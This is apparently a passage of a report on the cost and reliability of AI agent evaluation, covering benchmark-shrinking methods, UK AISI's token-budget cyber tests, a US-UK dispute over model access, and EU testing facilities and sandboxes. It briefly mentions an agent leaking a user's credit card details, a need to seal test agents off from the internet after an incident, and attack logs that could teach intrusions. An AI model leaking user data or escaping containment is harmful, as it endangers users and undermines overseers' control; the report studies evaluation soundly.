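Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. How much a task reveals about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1. On seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the tests about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times.

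The best selection method for each benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even for scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate, because a new scaffold can raise or lower every agent's score without changing the agents' order. The filter also needs five to ten agents to complete the full benchmark first, and it failed on SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the middle band.

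Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for savings by asking where the uncertainty in HAL's rankings comes from. For one benchmark, they express the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk))

n is the number of tasks and k is the number of scaffolds. M is the variation from lasting differences between models, T is the variation from some models suiting particular tasks, S is the variation from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is all other variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n but does not change S/k. An infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, and would not add more than about 0.10 on any benchmark.

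Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection could match the reliability of the full $47,000 set for about $19,000. If a tester accepts slightly lower reliability, about 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough, at $8,144. That would cut the cost nearly sixfold, well beyond Ndzomga's saving but far short of a hundredfold. Balanced selection only helps someone who wants to rank models in general. A buyer choosing between complete agents, each with its own scaffold, can already rank them with the existing benchmarks, which have a high reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for this purpose.

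Testers can also shorten the runs themselves. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run once further steps are unlikely to change its final result.

### What a ranking leaves out

These savings all preserve a ranking or a pass mark, but a safety tester usually wants to know how dangerous an agent is. The safest of ten agents may still be dangerous, and if all ten get better at breaking into computers by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

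Ndzomga's filter also removes the tasks that matter most for this purpose. Dropping the hardest tasks improves the ranking, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. But a new dangerous ability first appears as a success on a task that every earlier model failed, as happened with the second simulated network in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. A filter based on past results would have removed that task before Mythos Preview was tested. The filter also drops the tasks that agents nearly always complete, where a rare failure would show up. Ndzomga warns against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

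Ordinary scores also count all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so an average is a poor measure of the worst ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Stopping runs early could make severe failures even harder to detect, because an agent that has already failed its task may go on to do damage.

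A public tester could still use cheap rankings to decide which models deserve a longer look, and spend the savings on them.

### When spending more does not help

HAL's results are the best evidence against treating a large budget as a measure of quality. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with another scored 42% for $171. The two-point gap is about seven of 300 tasks, and each agent was run only once, so the two may well be equally good even though one cost about nine times as much. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, although longer runs can matter a great deal on other kinds of task.

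Many failures also involved obstacles outside the model, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for known kinds of problems, and found such obstacles in roughly 40% or more of the failed tasks. (Hugging Face misreads this as 40% of all runs.) On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the obstacles appeared in 56% of failures and 2% of successes. The team can't say how many agents would have succeeded without them, because another error might have followed.

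Some faults push scores up instead. Hugging Face notes that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks. Running the tests eight times would cost eight times as much and reproduce the same faults. Reading the transcripts costs much less, and in the team's spot checks of three benchmarks, people confirmed 87% to 100% of the problems the automated search had flagged. The team did not check how many problems the search had missed.

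### Sharing the logs

Companies, universities and auditors often pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and each may publish only a single accuracy figure that nobody else can build on. Hugging Face argues that sharing the detailed results would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined, even if each expensive result were used only twice. That seems too optimistic, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about as much. But shared results include the hard and easy tasks that the filter removes.

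The team behind the survey promotes a remedy, a common format and public store for test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each record states who ran the test, on which model and with what settings, and can include every prompt and answer. By May 2026 the store held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper estimates that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents.

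HAL publishes its complete logs, and researchers can reuse its results instead of paying for the runs again, as both Ndzomga and Hardy and colleagues did in their studies. Testers can also search old logs for a newly discovered kind of failure without running the agents again.

The quality of the records is a bigger problem than the format. In 98% of the store's entries, the service or software that ran the model is unknown or missing. This can matter a lot because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the new one came out. When Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models, one benchmark used a different selection of examples the second time. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, which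 had scored zero. The shared format exposed these discrepancies but was not always enough to explain them.

Publishing logs also makes tests less useful by exposing their answers. HAL encrypts its logs to keep bots from collecting them, although anyone can download the script that decrypts them. People who test for dangerous abilities have a stronger reason for secrecy, since a log of a successful cyberattack shows how to carry it out. A log only describes the model that produced it, so someone still has to pay the full cost of the first test of every new release.

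## The UK AI Security Institute: what larger test budgets reveal

Testers usually limit the tokens, steps or minutes a new model can use in each run, which keeps costs down and treats all models alike. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British government's science department, raised its limits to see what tests with the lower limits had missed.

Test-time compute is the computation a model may use while working on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the first experiment, in which AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Extra budget had rarely changed results before, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025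 onwards kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, and could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed.

### One long run, many budgets

AISI's researchers then tried other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, the researchers ran three successive models from each company on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with software telling the agent whether its answers were right and five without. The 398 tasks required 23,880 runs, slightly more than HAL's first 21,730. The researchers added earlier results from two cyber benchmarks. One is a set of 71 short, self-contained security tasks, and the other is the simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview completed.

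The agents in the main experiment could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent.

A single long run gives a result for every smaller budget too. If an agent with a 50-million-token cap solves a task after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at every budget below 12 million and as a success from there on. Averaging over all the runs produces a curve:

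S(t) = the share of runs that have solved their task within t tokens

AISI therefore runs the agent only at the largest budget. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. It also ensures that the curve never falls, because a run still counts as a success even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What the extra tokens bought

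Agents solved about 8% of the 71 short cyber tasks, or about six, only after using at least 10 million tokens. Under a 10-million-token cap, these tasks would have looked impossible.

For the public benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared their own limits with the budgets other testers typically use. The gains in the table are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

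| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
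| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks.

The software figures look much smaller than those in *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary for a wider audience. It reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, up to 5 million tokens. The summary doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but the exam figure is almost certainly relative. The models gained only 11.9 points on average between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so they can't have gained 22 points over part of that range. Their average score at 5 million tokens was about 42%, so a relative gain of 22% would mean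 it had risen from about 34%. If the software figure is also relative, it amounts to roughly 13 percentage points.

Almost all of the software gain must then come between 1 million and 7 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 1 million and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Public evaluations with larger budgets already cover those ranges, so a tester would miss much of the gain only at the low end of published budgets. Readers often can't tell whether an evaluation used a low or high budget, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked give no token limit.

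### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared the time people take on 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or a little more slowly (time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0). Because the comparison uses only the most token-efficient successful run for each task, inefficient agents can't fully explain the pattern.

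No model completed the 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. If the same rate applied to other tasks, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop every agent on tasks longer than about an hour and 40 minutes. Shorter tasks would still get a full attempt, so the cap would remove only the successes on longer tasks, which are needed to measure how long a task a model can handle.

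The relationship is only a rough guide because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This implies a larger increase than AISI's own estimate, which is at most 60-fold from a minute to an hour. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it released these figures.

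AISI estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best current models on cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, it increases from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Progress also appears faster at the higher cap. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper in relative terms. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher cap and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

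AISI had earlier published a doubling time of 4.7 months. Much of the apparent acceleration since that estimate comes from looking at more recent models rather than from raising the cap. The earlier estimate also used the low cap, but it covered models going back to late 2024. Leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, according to AISI.

### When a score is only a lower bound

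If a curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score shows what the model can do with that budget, and more tokens would probably produce a higher one. The score is then a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by measuring how much the score y rises over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as flat if g, the gain in score for each tenfold increase in tokens, is below one percentage point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens counts as still rising. Each model made 355 runs on the short cyber tasks, so two successes during that doubling are enough. That would be weak evidence for any one model, but all ten models were still rising by this measure, as were all six on TerminalBench. On the simulated network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

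AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Going from 2 million to 4 million takes an extra 2 million tokens per run, while going from 50 million to 100 million would take an extra 50 million for the same gain. The curve must level off eventually because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but its early part doesn't show where.

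A low cap can also distort comparisons between models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, warns that scores at a fixed budget can rank systems in the wrong order as well as understate their abilities. One model may lead at a million tokens and another at 50 million.

AISI's results suggest that a low token cap reduces newer models' scores the most, though not on every benchmark. The newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a cyber task of average difficulty in at least two runs. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was 3.5 points. Once they had begun to succeed, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on three of the six benchmarks where the researchers measured this. The other three showed little or no such pattern. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training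 Compute Thresholds*, a separate analysis, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. A newer model may therefore need a higher cap simply because it can keep working productively for longer.

### Choosing a budget

AISI now tests large models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". Testers would raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks, so that a poor result reflects the model's ability rather than the budget cap. However, they have to go past that point to find it, and it differs between kinds of task and may change with each new model.

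Irregular has proposed using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that the lowest point is a sensible place to stop. That suits someone who wants to know whether an attack would be economical, but a tester looking for the worst a model can do has to continue, because successes still occur beyond that point, at a higher cost.

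The right budget also depends on which users the test is meant to represent. A low cap shows roughly what a casual user could get from a model, but a high cap is needed to show what a well-funded group could get. As tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford the larger budget.

Cheaper runs might predict the results of expensive ones, and AISI is working on methods for this. The steady gain from each doubling of the budget makes such forecasts look easy, at least over a short range, but a forecast based only on completions can have nothing to extrapolate from. On the simulated network, for example, every agent would have failed if stopped at 10 million tokens. Partial progress is more useful here. AISI records how many of the 32 steps an agent completes, so a tester could see that one model was getting much closer than another.

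### Where longer runs did not help

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious about explaining the HealthBench result. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the scaffold may not suit the task, or the grader, GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, may fail to give better answers higher scores.

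*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, found that larger budgets raised success on a benchmark of attack tasks but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. In the defensive tasks, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial clue. If this holds more widely, tests with low budget caps will understate what AI can do for attackers more than what it can do for defenders. This is one study with one benchmark for each side, so the difference could easily come from the particular tasks.

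Some of the measured gains also depend on telling the agent whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points with this feedback and nine without it. Someone who asks a model a hard question usually can't provide such feedback, but an attacker often can, because a break-in attempt either works or fails. Tests that include feedback are therefore reasonable for assessing cyber misuse, but a poor guide to how a model would perform as an adviser.

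The same applies to crediting a model for any correct answer it gives. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

A tester can also spend the same tokens on several short runs instead of a single long one. Splitting the budget ten ways, and counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, results level off with longer runs, but using more runs raised the share of tasks with an answer above a set standard from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the average gain was under three points, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

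All of these results come from one fairly simple scaffold. A better scaffold could raise the curves or change where they flatten, so the researchers regard their figures as conservative.

### What AISI can do with its resources

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The short cyber tasks cost AISI an average of about $10 per run, so a full set of 355 runs costs roughly $3,600 per model. A government tester with a far smaller budget could afford that.

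Longer tasks are more expensive. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding an existing program from scratch, a job that would take a human engineer weeks. At the rate of AISI's most expensive runs, just under $60 for up to 50 million tokens, a billion-token run would cost about $1,200. Running a hundred such tasks five times each would cost $600,000 for one model. AISI might still be able to pay that for a few important releases, but few other public testers could, and the expense would be hard to justify for every new version.

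AISI also has people who can design such tests, which is harder to arrange than paying for tokens. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay. They also report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, that nonprofits around the world use its evaluation software, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but companies would have had little reason to keep submitting models if AISI had found nothing.

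Because AISI has tested models since 2023, it can also measure change with some consistency. It reports that models completed under 5% of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In cybersecurity, models in 2023 could complete tasks meant for someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they could complete some expert tasks.

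*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their largest models. The guidance is voluntary because AISI has no legal power over the companies.

### Access that others can withdraw

That lack of power matters most for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the largest developers. All 12 models in the test-time compute study came from two American companies, and Anthropic supplied one of them, Mythos Preview, for evaluation. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it much as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased version or to switch off the filters against misuse.

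On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. They cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

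The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find unknown software weaknesses is a real security concern, and a short delay would give the US time to fix the most urgent ones. The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always prevented AISI from testing new models, since it had tested Mythos Preview that spring.

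By the time of the report, Anthropic had already withheld its newer Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and was offering it only to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

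The White House appears to have changed its mind within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph said the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters attributed the reversal to the Telegraph alone, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

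Some accounts describe the original request more strongly than Politico did. Butcher, for example, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Politico wrote that it asked them to wait. The result for AISI was much the same, because a company that depends on the US government's approval has good reason to treat a request as an order. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

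The two reports were only 17 days apart, but even a short interruption can make AISI miss a whole evaluation. METR needs one to two weeks for a standard evaluation once it has access, and runs with very large budgets may take longer. A company that releases a model during an interruption gets no findings from AISI in time to act on them before release.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, which would protect it if a company lost interest in cooperating. That right would help much less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and more money wouldn't solve that problem either.

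Researchers can test open-weight models without permission, but this is only a partial substitute for testing closed models. AISI reports that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well in its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even at the slower of AISI's two estimated rates of progress, the length of cyber task that the best closed models can complete would double between one and three times in that period.

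## The EU's sector testing facilities and regulatory sandboxes

Unlike AISI, which tests models, the four sector facilities funded by the European Union test AI products, such as a crop sprayer that recognises weeds or software that handles hospital paperwork. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox. The facilities mostly help companies find out whether their products work, and the sandboxes mostly help them find out what the law requires, though the two schemes overlap.

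### Four facilities for products close to market

The EU launched its Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) in 2023. The European Commission describes them as large reference sites where technology providers from across Europe can test AI software and robots in real-world environments. Each facility is a network of existing institutes, and together they have sites in 16 member states.

The agrifoodTEF facility covers farming and food. TEF-Health, for medical software and robots, has 51 member organisations in ten countries and is led from the Charité hospital in Berlin, according to Health Portugal's *TEF-Health*. AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing, has 25 institutions in eight countries, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *AI-MATTERS as an innovation driver for AI in the European manufacturing sector*. CitCom.ai works with cities on energy, transport and local services. Connected Automated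 Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* gives adaptive street lighting and predicting pedestrian flows as examples.

Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the total is over €220 million. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to the European Commission, and the rest from other EU funds, national or regional governments, or the institutes themselves. AI-MATTERS runs from 2023 to 2027, according to *AI-MATTERS*, a page from its Czech partner, CIIRC. Even with €60 million, the top of the range, an equal split would give each of its 25 institutions only about €480,000 a year.

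The facilities take products at Technology Readiness Levels 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in normal use). At level 6 the developer has demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment, and at level 7 a prototype works in the place where people will use it. By then a company has a nearly finished product and wants to know whether it works outside the laboratory.

AI-MATTERS offers studies that assess the economic potential of AI in a factory without physical testing, and tests that end in a certificate or suitability report, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *AI-MATTERS*. It also runs experiments to compare possible solutions for one customer. AgrifoodTEF, the farming facility, has a catalogue of more than 200 services and hopes to help over 5,000 innovators, at least 75% of them small or medium-sized companies. Its partners were delivering just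 over 50 of those services at the time of the European Commission's *Digital success stories AI testing and experimentation facilities AgrifoodTEF*.

### Two months in a Portuguese hospital

Health Force, which develops AI agents for hospital administration, got a two-month pilot through TEF-Health at ULS Coimbra, a public hospital organisation in Portugal. TEF-Health's *Health Force & ULS Coimbra* explains that the company needed real hospital infrastructure, non-clinical data and a live environment, none of which a small company can easily build itself.

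TEF-Health's *Health Force AI Pilot for Hospital Administrative Automation* describes a pilot in which AI agents took over monthly administrative work at a hospital. The partners first chose tasks worth automating, wrote a test protocol and watched how data moved through the hospital. They checked whether the output was usable and met compliance expectations, and whether the data was accurate before publishing it in anonymised form on a secure platform. They held two monthly review meetings, and the company used the results to improve its algorithm.

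The product reached readiness level 6, and the target was level 7. TEF-Health concludes that the agents eliminated manual work, and quotes the company's founder to the same effect. But it published no error rate, count of completed tasks or figure for hours saved, so nobody else can judge how well the agents worked.

The pilot was also short for the kind of work it covered. If the agents did a monthly task for two months, they did it about twice. At 95% confidence, two faultless runs would rule out only failure rates above 78%. Each run may have involved hundreds of entries, and checking those would give a much better estimate of the error rate per entry. But errors in the same monthly report are likely to be correlated, so the entries would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

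It was still a sensible test. A benchmark can't show whether an agent works with a particular hospital's computer systems or whether staff can use its output, and two months is long enough to find the more obvious problems with either.

### Measurement and advice

The farming facility has the clearest examples of measurement. Its Austrian partner, Josephinum Research, tested a weed sprayer made by the company Farm-ING, recording where the liquid landed and analysing how accurately it reached its targets. agrifoodTEF's *Spot-on for the Future* reports that the sprayer used up to 90% less pesticide and could treat spots as small as 35 mm. The 90% figure is a best case, so readers can't tell what a typical field would save. For a similar product, agrifoodTEF's *Optronia* gives contradictory figures, reporting a reduction of "more than 90%" in one place and "up to 90%" in another.

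Such tests can produce many trials quickly. Optronia's sensor works at speeds of up to 30 km/h. If there were one weed per metre, an hour at that speed would provide 30,000 trials. By the rule of three, a sensor that missed none would have a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. But the weeds in one field share soil and light, so the trials aren't independent, and a tester would learn more by moving to another field than by spending a second hour in the same one.

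Moving a test to another field or growth stage takes time. When agrifoodTEF tests weeding robots on cereals, the testers set the row spacing to suit the robot and choose the plants' growth stage (agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Automatic Machines and Agricultural Robots*). For another of its services, the testing period typically follows the growing season (agrifoodTEF's *Validation of work result under real conditions crop production robotics*). Laboratory work can go faster. A Belgian institute tested the battery, powertrain and spray quality of a nursery robot made by Exobotic Technologies before the first buyer, in Sweden, was due to use it from March to October 2026 (agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries*).

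TEF-Health also measures performance. For the company Bee Medic, a German university compared camera-based models for tracking breathing, both when people moved a lot and when they stayed still. TEF-Health's *Breathing tracking model evaluation* includes no results, but the comparison is the right one for a product that has to work on patients who move.

Other services are closer to consultancy. TEF-Health's *CardioAI pilot for ECG analysis and CE certification* says that the developer of CardioAI, which interprets heart recordings, wanted help with technical documents, faults that auditors had found in its quality management, and a strategy for entering the EU market. In TEF-Health's *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI*, experts reviewed how a Belgian hospital prepared its data, evaluated its prediction software and deployed it, then made recommendations. Such reviews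 may well improve a product, but they don't measure how often it is wrong.

Customers of CitCom.ai, the smart-cities facility, seem to want testing more than legal help. Researchers who analysed 26 experiments there sorted its services into seven categories and linked each to the older idea of a testbed, a regulatory sandbox or a "living lab", where people try a product in everyday surroundings. Customers used testbed services most, by a clear margin, followed by the three living-lab categories. They used the sandbox category least, which the researchers attributed to sandboxes still being in development. The sample is small and limited to one facility, and it doesn't show how good the tests were.

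Some experiments are better described as trial use. In the Belgian city of Mechelen, the company XenomatiX mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycle routes with lasers and cameras, which gave the city a detailed dataset for planning repairs. The European Commission's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai* gives no figure for the map's accuracy. A reader asked in the comments how the organisers had designed the validation protocol and which groups of users had taken part. In reply, Thomas De Meester of imec, a research institute involved in CitCom.ai, defended the general approach but gave no details of the protocol.

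Nearly all these accounts come from the facilities themselves, which choose what to publish. agrifoodTEF's *Success Stories* lists 22 cases. A company whose product did badly has little reason to appear there, so we can't tell from these cases how often the facilities find serious faults. They do find some. A Swedish cyber range tested a portable heart monitor made by Kiwok, found potential security vulnerabilities and advised the company on fixing them.

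### Sandboxes under the AI Act

Financial regulators were the first to run regulatory sandboxes. The AI Act requires national authorities in each EU country to run at least one for AI, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed it by a year. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI systems whose use the law treats as dangerous to health, safety or rights.

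| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have an operating sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, the developer of a recruitment system would have four months to use it before the high-risk rules applied.

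A company that develops an AI system, or plans to, can apply to enter a regulatory sandbox. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Under the plan, the company can develop, train and test its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The plan can include trials in real-world conditions. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority takes part in the supervision.

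In return, the company gets guidance on what the law requires and an exit report on what it did and found. The company can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the authorities must take the report positively into account. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for any damage to others.

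A company can also run real-world trials outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, extendable once by six more. The amending regulation extended this option to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow such trials for another group of products, including vehicles, aircraft and machinery, once they have adopted a framework.

None of this obliges an authority to measure anything itself. A company could leave a sandbox knowing whether its product counts as high-risk but not how often it fails. If a sandbox needs measurements, a TEF could supply them, and the Commission lists support for sandboxes among the facilities' possible roles.

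It is too early to say how well this works. The Commission's page on the facilities, last updated in September 2026, mentions sandboxes as partners but doesn't give any results or the number of sandboxes operating. The amending regulation cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and those authorities also have to run the sandboxes.

Officials who watch a system being developed in a sandbox can learn things that a finished application would not show them, and the developer can correct a legal problem while it is still easy to fix. But the Act also tasks sandboxes with speeding up access to the EU market. An authority that chose the participants and wants its scheme to look successful may go easy on them, and countries might compete for companies by offering gentler supervision.

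The closest thing to a sandbox for large models is an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office, part of the Commission, now has the option to open. It would be for AI in very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. A developer's chatbot based on its own model could qualify, but the sandbox would cover only the chatbot and not the underlying model, over which the Commission has separate powers. Small and mid-sized companies would also have priority, and few of them train the largest models.

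### Could a facility host a large model?

A TEF could test a large model over the internet like any other customer. But it would need to run the model on its own machines to examine the model's internal workings, to be sure the version didn't change during the test, or to keep its test tasks entirely private.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. These trained parameters, called weights, then take up 1,000 GB. Large models run on chips called accelerators, and a common type has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 13 accelerators. Since these usually come in servers of eight, the facility would in practice need two servers, with 1,280 GB of memory in total.

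| Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | 80 GB accelerators to hold them | Eight-chip servers | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 | 560 GB |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 | 280 GB |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 | 140 GB |

Storing the parameters less precisely reduces the hardware needed but can change the model's answers, so a tester who compresses a model too far is no longer testing the model people use. Newer accelerators also help, since a single server with eight 192 GB chips would hold the version that uses one byte per parameter.

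Servers with enough memory to load a model may not have enough left over to test it quickly. While a model works, it keeps a record of the text it has processed, which takes more memory as the text gets longer and as more agents run at once. If each agent needed 10 GB, to take an illustrative figure, two servers could run 28 agents at a time, and METR's usual 1,000 or so runs would take 36 batches. Assuming eight hours per batch, also for illustration, the whole set would take 12 days, compared with the one day theoretically possible on a developer's computers.

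Two servers would be a large purchase for one institute with €480,000 a year but not for a whole facility, and the facility might not have to buy them. The EU has 19 AI Factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to computing power on Europe's supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). The Commission says the TEFs work with them. Large supercomputers have thousands of accelerators, so a request for 16 would be modest. A tester would still need to get them at short notice when a new model came out. It would also need to seal off the agents from the internet, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed.

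The AI Factories are therefore a good solution to the hardware shortage, but only for open-weight models. Running a closed model on a supercomputer requires its weights, which developers guard closely because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying or keeping its safeguards. If the developer provides access on its own computers instead, as OpenAI did for METR, the tester hardly needs an AI Factory.

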